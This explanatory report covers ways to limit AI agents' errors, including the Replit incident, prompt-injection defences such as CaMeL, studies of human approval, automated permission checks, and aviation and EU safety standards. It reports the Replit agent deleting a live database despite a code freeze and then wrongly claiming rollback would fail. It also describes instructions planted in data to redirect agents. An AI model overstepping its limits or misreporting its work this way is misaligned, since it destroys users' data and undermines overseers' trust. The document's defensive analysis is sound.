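Constrained decoding limits what a model can write. Before the model selects each token, a program gives a probability of zero to every token that would break the required format. The shop could require the word "approve" or "refuse" followed by an amount in dollars, and every complete response would then have that form. The payment program would not have to interpret free text, but the format would not stop the gift-card model from refusing. A strict format can also cause errors, because a model that would otherwise have asked for more information has to choose one of the two words. The shop should therefore add a third option that sends the request to staff.

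Permissions limit what an agent can do. The refund agent's account might be able to read orders and submit refunds but not change prices or delete records. The database enforces these limits, so the shop doesn't have to predict what mistakes the model will make. However, permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

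### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. SaaStr's account mentions eleven separate warnings in capital letters. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that the project's instruction file also read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, and that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

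These instructions were all in words, and the model could fail to follow them. A separate test database would have limited the damage. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, and that the agent had direct access to it. The shared database explains why the agent's command did so much damage. With access only to a test copy, the agent could have made the same mistake without touching any live records. The agent later generated an explanation that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of why it ran the command.

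Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy.

The agent can still affect live data, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a renamed column loses its contents if the user doesn't confirm that it was only renamed. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

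### Keeping instructions apart from data

A language model reads its instructions and its data as one text, so it may treat a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates instructions from data. It builds on an earlier design by the software developer Simon Willison, who welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on the problem.

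*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails or documents and extracts specific values from them. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

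For a refund, the plan might be to extract the order number from the customer's message, look up the order and refund the card on record. Nothing in the message could add another refund to this plan. The second model could still extract the wrong order number, because CaMeL controls which steps the system takes and where values may go, but not whether the values are correct.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models working in teams of agents. On average, instructions planted in the data succeeded in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. But on a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The first model has to write its plan before seeing any data, so it must know the format of every tool's results in advance and can't change the plan if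 the results contain something unexpected.

The remaining 0.2% occurred when one agent included outside text in its instructions to another. Each agent satisfied its own guarantee, but the team did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points. After this change, none of the test cases succeeded.

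CaMeL checks actions one at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about what must eventually happen. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. Their extension checks the whole plan before the first action and sends it back for repair if some path through it would break the rule. The shop could enforce a similar rule more simply, with a timer that sends staff any request left undecided for two days.

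### Undoing mistakes

If the shop held each refund for a day before sending it to the bank, it could cancel any mistake that somebody noticed in time. Replit keeps a history of both databases, and users can recover a deleted live database within seven days. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that permission requests show whether an action can be undone, so that users don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky.

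Holding refunds protects the shop only if somebody finds the mistake. If staff check a random tenth of the held refunds, they will see only about a tenth of the wrong ones, so it would be better to check the largest refunds first. Some actions cannot be delayed or reversed. For example, nobody can unsend an email that has revealed a customer's address.

### How well do people catch errors?

The shop could instead ask an employee to approve each action. Three studies from 2026 measured how well people do this when supervising an agent.

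Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

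*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains the raw invoices.

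| Test | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of those that they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did worst when dangerous requests were rare, as they usually are in practice. However, Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own at risk, and the company was using the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. If the shop's staff caught only 14% of the refund model's 20 daily mistakes, about 17 would get through each day.

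Reviewers make better decisions when they have more information. Hossain and colleagues' best design showed them the user's original restriction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. Most of the gain came from these added facts, since a plain log of them did nearly as well, and the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. With the best design, reviewers also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

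Even experts can be misled by an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings by very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another experiment, in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

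Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of approval requests. Some of Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the system asked about. Overall they stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions, fewer than the participants who reviewed each action individually. Other users give up on approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, actions had gone through without review.

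The shop would therefore have to measure how much human approval, including the decisions staff make when the system abstains, lowers the failure rate.

### Does a more capable model need fewer limits?

A better model breaks the rules less often. Reddy and colleagues' checks blocked at least one action in 83 of 250 attempts by GPT-4o mini, but in only 43 of 250 by GPT-5.2. Stronger models also lose less performance when they work within limits. CaMeL lowered the success rate of the two strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test by 13.4 points, compared with the average of 21.6. The limits are equally strict for weaker and stronger models, so a more capable model keeps more of its performance under the same guarantee.

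As real violations become rare, however, a larger share of the blocks are false alarms. Suppose a check catches every violation but also blocks 0.5% of valid refunds. If a weak model breaks the rule in 50 of 1,000 requests, the check blocks those and about five valid ones. If a stronger model breaks it once, the check still blocks about five valid refunds, so five of its six blocks are mistakes. The shop might then want to remove the check, even though nothing else would stop the one real violation. Reddy and colleagues saw a related problem with GPT-5.2, which did worse on three tasks where the checks intervened.

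People also widen the permissions of agents they use. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and most of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Fatigue with permission requests may explain much of this, but Anthropic also says fewer interruptions let users leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks.

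In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for many users. In an experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But this is a measured rate and not a guarantee, because the check relies on a model's classification. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Giving a more accurate model wider permissions can increase the potential losses from its mistakes. Suppose the shop's current model decides 1,000 requests a day, gets 2% wrong, and can pay up to $200 per refund. On a typical day, its 20 or so mistakes could cost at most about $4,000. If a new model gets only 0.2% wrong but can pay up to $3,000 per refund, two mistakes could cost up to $6,000.

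The shop might also give the new model work it would never have given the old one, such as settling complaints with a mixture of refunds, replacements and discounts. A monitor could still cap the cost of each settlement, but it could not check whether the offer was fair.

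## What do safety standards accept?

The refund shop can choose how many mistakes it will tolerate, but the makers of aircraft and chemical plants have to satisfy a regulator. The more harm a failure could do, the less often safety standards allow it to happen. For software, though, they mostly accept evidence of careful development instead of a measured failure rate. Model-written code can fit into this system because engineers can check it before anyone uses it, but a model that makes decisions in operation fits badly. In late 2026, several rules for such models were still drafts or had not yet taken effect.

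### From harm to a permitted failure rate

In civil aviation, the worst effect of a failure determines how rare it must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these limits for large aircraft:

| Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
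| Major, such as physical distress or injuries to passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as a small number of deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators calculated the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of such accidents, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

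The FAA requires both that the calculated probability of a catastrophe be low and that no single failure can cause one, so a designer cannot rely on one very dependable part.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in many industries. Britain's safety regulator uses it to judge whether a company has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, according to Ladkin (2008). Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the company can accept one overflow in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off must then fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. This puts it in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Daniels and Tudor reproduce:

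| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed only rarely | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

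The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. Suppose a shut-off device fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If a plant needs it once a year, it will fail about once in 10,000 years, or 88 million hours. If the plant needs it every hour, it will fail about every 14 months.

Confusing the two columns can make a system look far safer than it is. The refund model gets 1 decision in 50 wrong, which would put it in SIL 1 by the first column. But it makes 1,000 decisions a day, so it makes a mistake about every 72 minutes. If those mistakes were dangerous, SIL 1 would allow at most one about every 11 years by the second column.

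### Why aviation software has no failure rate

Engineers can test a simple system in every state it can enter. The FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it lets manufacturers rely instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process intended to keep errors out. The process becomes stricter as the possible harm increases.

For software, the usual process is DO-178C, a standard from the aviation body RTCA. It has 71 objectives for Level A software, which could cause a catastrophe, and 26 for Level D, which could cause only minor effects. Engineers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "approve if the request is within 30 days and the amount is no more than the price", this takes three tests: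 one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails.

Meeting these objectives does not establish a failure rate for the software. Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C warns against treating a software level as a failure rate, and gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because confidence in the available methods was too low. Testing to show, with 95% confidence, that software fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about 34,000 years, even with ten copies running at once. IEC 61508 has a similar gap. It sets a failure target for a whole safety function, but *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) observes that it does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead.

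A good process does not prove that the software meets the target either. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) argued that nobody had shown a reliable link between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. The best developers he knew of had delivered a smart-card system with about four defects per 100,000 lines. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show how often the defects would cause a failure. Ladkin recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates.

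The safety record of airliners is some evidence that the process works. However, that record comes from conventional software that engineers wrote from detailed requirements, so it provides little support for applying the process to a trained model.

### Is the model a tool or a component?

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers how to qualify the tools engineers use to develop aircraft software. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates part of the required process and nobody otherwise verifies its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools that write Level A code nobody will check, and meeting it is about as demanding as meeting Level A itself. A tool that only looks for errors can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so it usually needs much less evidence.

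If a language model writes flight-control code and engineers then carry out every review and test that DO-178C requires, the model needs no qualification, because those reviews and tests check the code itself. Frequent model errors make the project take longer but don't change the evidence required.

To skip those checks, the engineers would have to qualify the model. They would need precise requirements for its output and evidence that it meets them, which nobody can supply for a general language model. It would be more practical to have the model write proofs and to qualify the proof checker, which is far smaller. A supplement to DO-178C already allows formal proof to replace some testing.

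The checks also have to be independent enough to find the model's mistakes. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do much of the verification. If a second copy of the same model wrote the tests, it could misread a requirement in the same way as the first.

Code stays the same after engineers verify it, but a model in operation produces a new output for every input. Engineers therefore have to check each output before it takes effect or provide evidence about the model itself. A notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes the first option, in which conventionally developed safety monitors limit what the whole system can do. Most of the evidence must then be about the monitors, which can enforce only rules that a program can check.

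Evidence about the model is hard to fit into DO-178C. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements, and that high accuracy alone does not satisfy this. A programmer can point to the line of code that applies the 30-day limit, but in a trained network the limit may depend on millions of weights. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also almost useless, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test might run every line.

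### Can a good record replace development evidence?

IEC 61508 offers another route, "proven in use", for existing software. A company uses records of past operation to show that the software is reliable enough, even if its developers did not follow the standard. The upper limit for SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, the company needs 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a function meets this limit.

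Ladkin and Littlewood object to companies that simply "put in the numbers". They imagine a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, which looks like more than enough for SIL 3. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on what has happened since it started, so one trial has to run from start-up to shut-down. The trial's input is everything the system receives in that time and when it receives it. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how the client could show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones.

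Two examples show how a small difference in operating conditions can matter. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, a perfect record in the old application is no evidence about the resulting failures. In the second example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

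Daniels and Tudor cite the more famous case of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of a changed operating environment. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, which is stricter than a modest target requires. If 1 request in 1,000 is of a new kind and the rest have the same distribution as before, the failure rate can rise by at most about 1 in 1,000. The refund shop could accept that increase, but for a target of one failure in 10 million, the same change could make the whole record useless as evidence.

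They also require the software to be deterministic. But the refund model's randomness doesn't necessarily prevent the calculation, because making a fresh random choice on each request can still give independent trials with a constant chance of failure.

The refund model is less likely to meet the standards' other conditions. The company must detect every failure, but few customers report a refund they should not have received. The software must also stay the same, but providers regularly replace their models. A company could use a long record to estimate the model's error rate, but it could rarely claim that the model was proven in use.

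### Rules for learned components in late 2026

The major sets of rules for learned components rely on different combinations of documented development, measured performance and structured argument, and none requires a proof that the model is correct.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) mainly asks machine learning developers for a documented process. Its guidance centres on "learning assurance", or evidence about how they chose their data, trained the model and tested it on new cases. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present.

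Binding rules are further away. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. In September the agency had not yet responded to the comments or published its planned second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a technical standard for aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. According to their 2025 presentation, the draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. It went no higher than assurance level C, which corresponds to major failures, so it would not cover a model whose mistakes could by themselves cause a crash.

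ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for road vehicles, calls for a structured safety argument. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) value the specification because it treats the risks of AI directly instead of patching a conventional method. Such an argument is often called a safety case or, more generally, an assurance case. NCC Group (2026), a security company, defines an assurance case as evidence and arguments that support a claim, usually that the developers understand the risks and have reduced them to an acceptable level.

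The developers of a car that has to avoid pedestrians might argue that its camera rarely misses anyone and that radar will stop the car when the camera does. They would support the first claim with tests in darkness and rain, and the second with tests of the radar and brakes. A record of real driving, like Waymo's, could support the overall claim. A safety case can combine all this evidence, and it shows a reviewer where to look for weaknesses. But it cannot make up for poor evidence. If the camera and radar both fail in heavy snow, for instance, the argument fails too.

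The EU AI Act requires measured performance as well as documentation. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also resist errors and faults as far as possible, for example with backup systems. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so the providers of the gift-card model and the erratic one could both truthfully declare 98%.

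The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, the Act applies directly to medical devices but applies to cars and aircraft mainly through the laws for those industries. The regulation requires future aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account.

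US medical-device rules address how to update a model without repeating the approval process, a question the others mostly leave open. Since 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. Under guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each version passes the agreed tests.

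This combines a documented process with measured performance. For example, a company could plan to retrain a tumour-detection model on scans from more hospitals, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of cases. The plan has to describe the changes in advance, but a manufacturer that builds a device on another company's language model may not know what the next version will change or when the provider will retire the current one.
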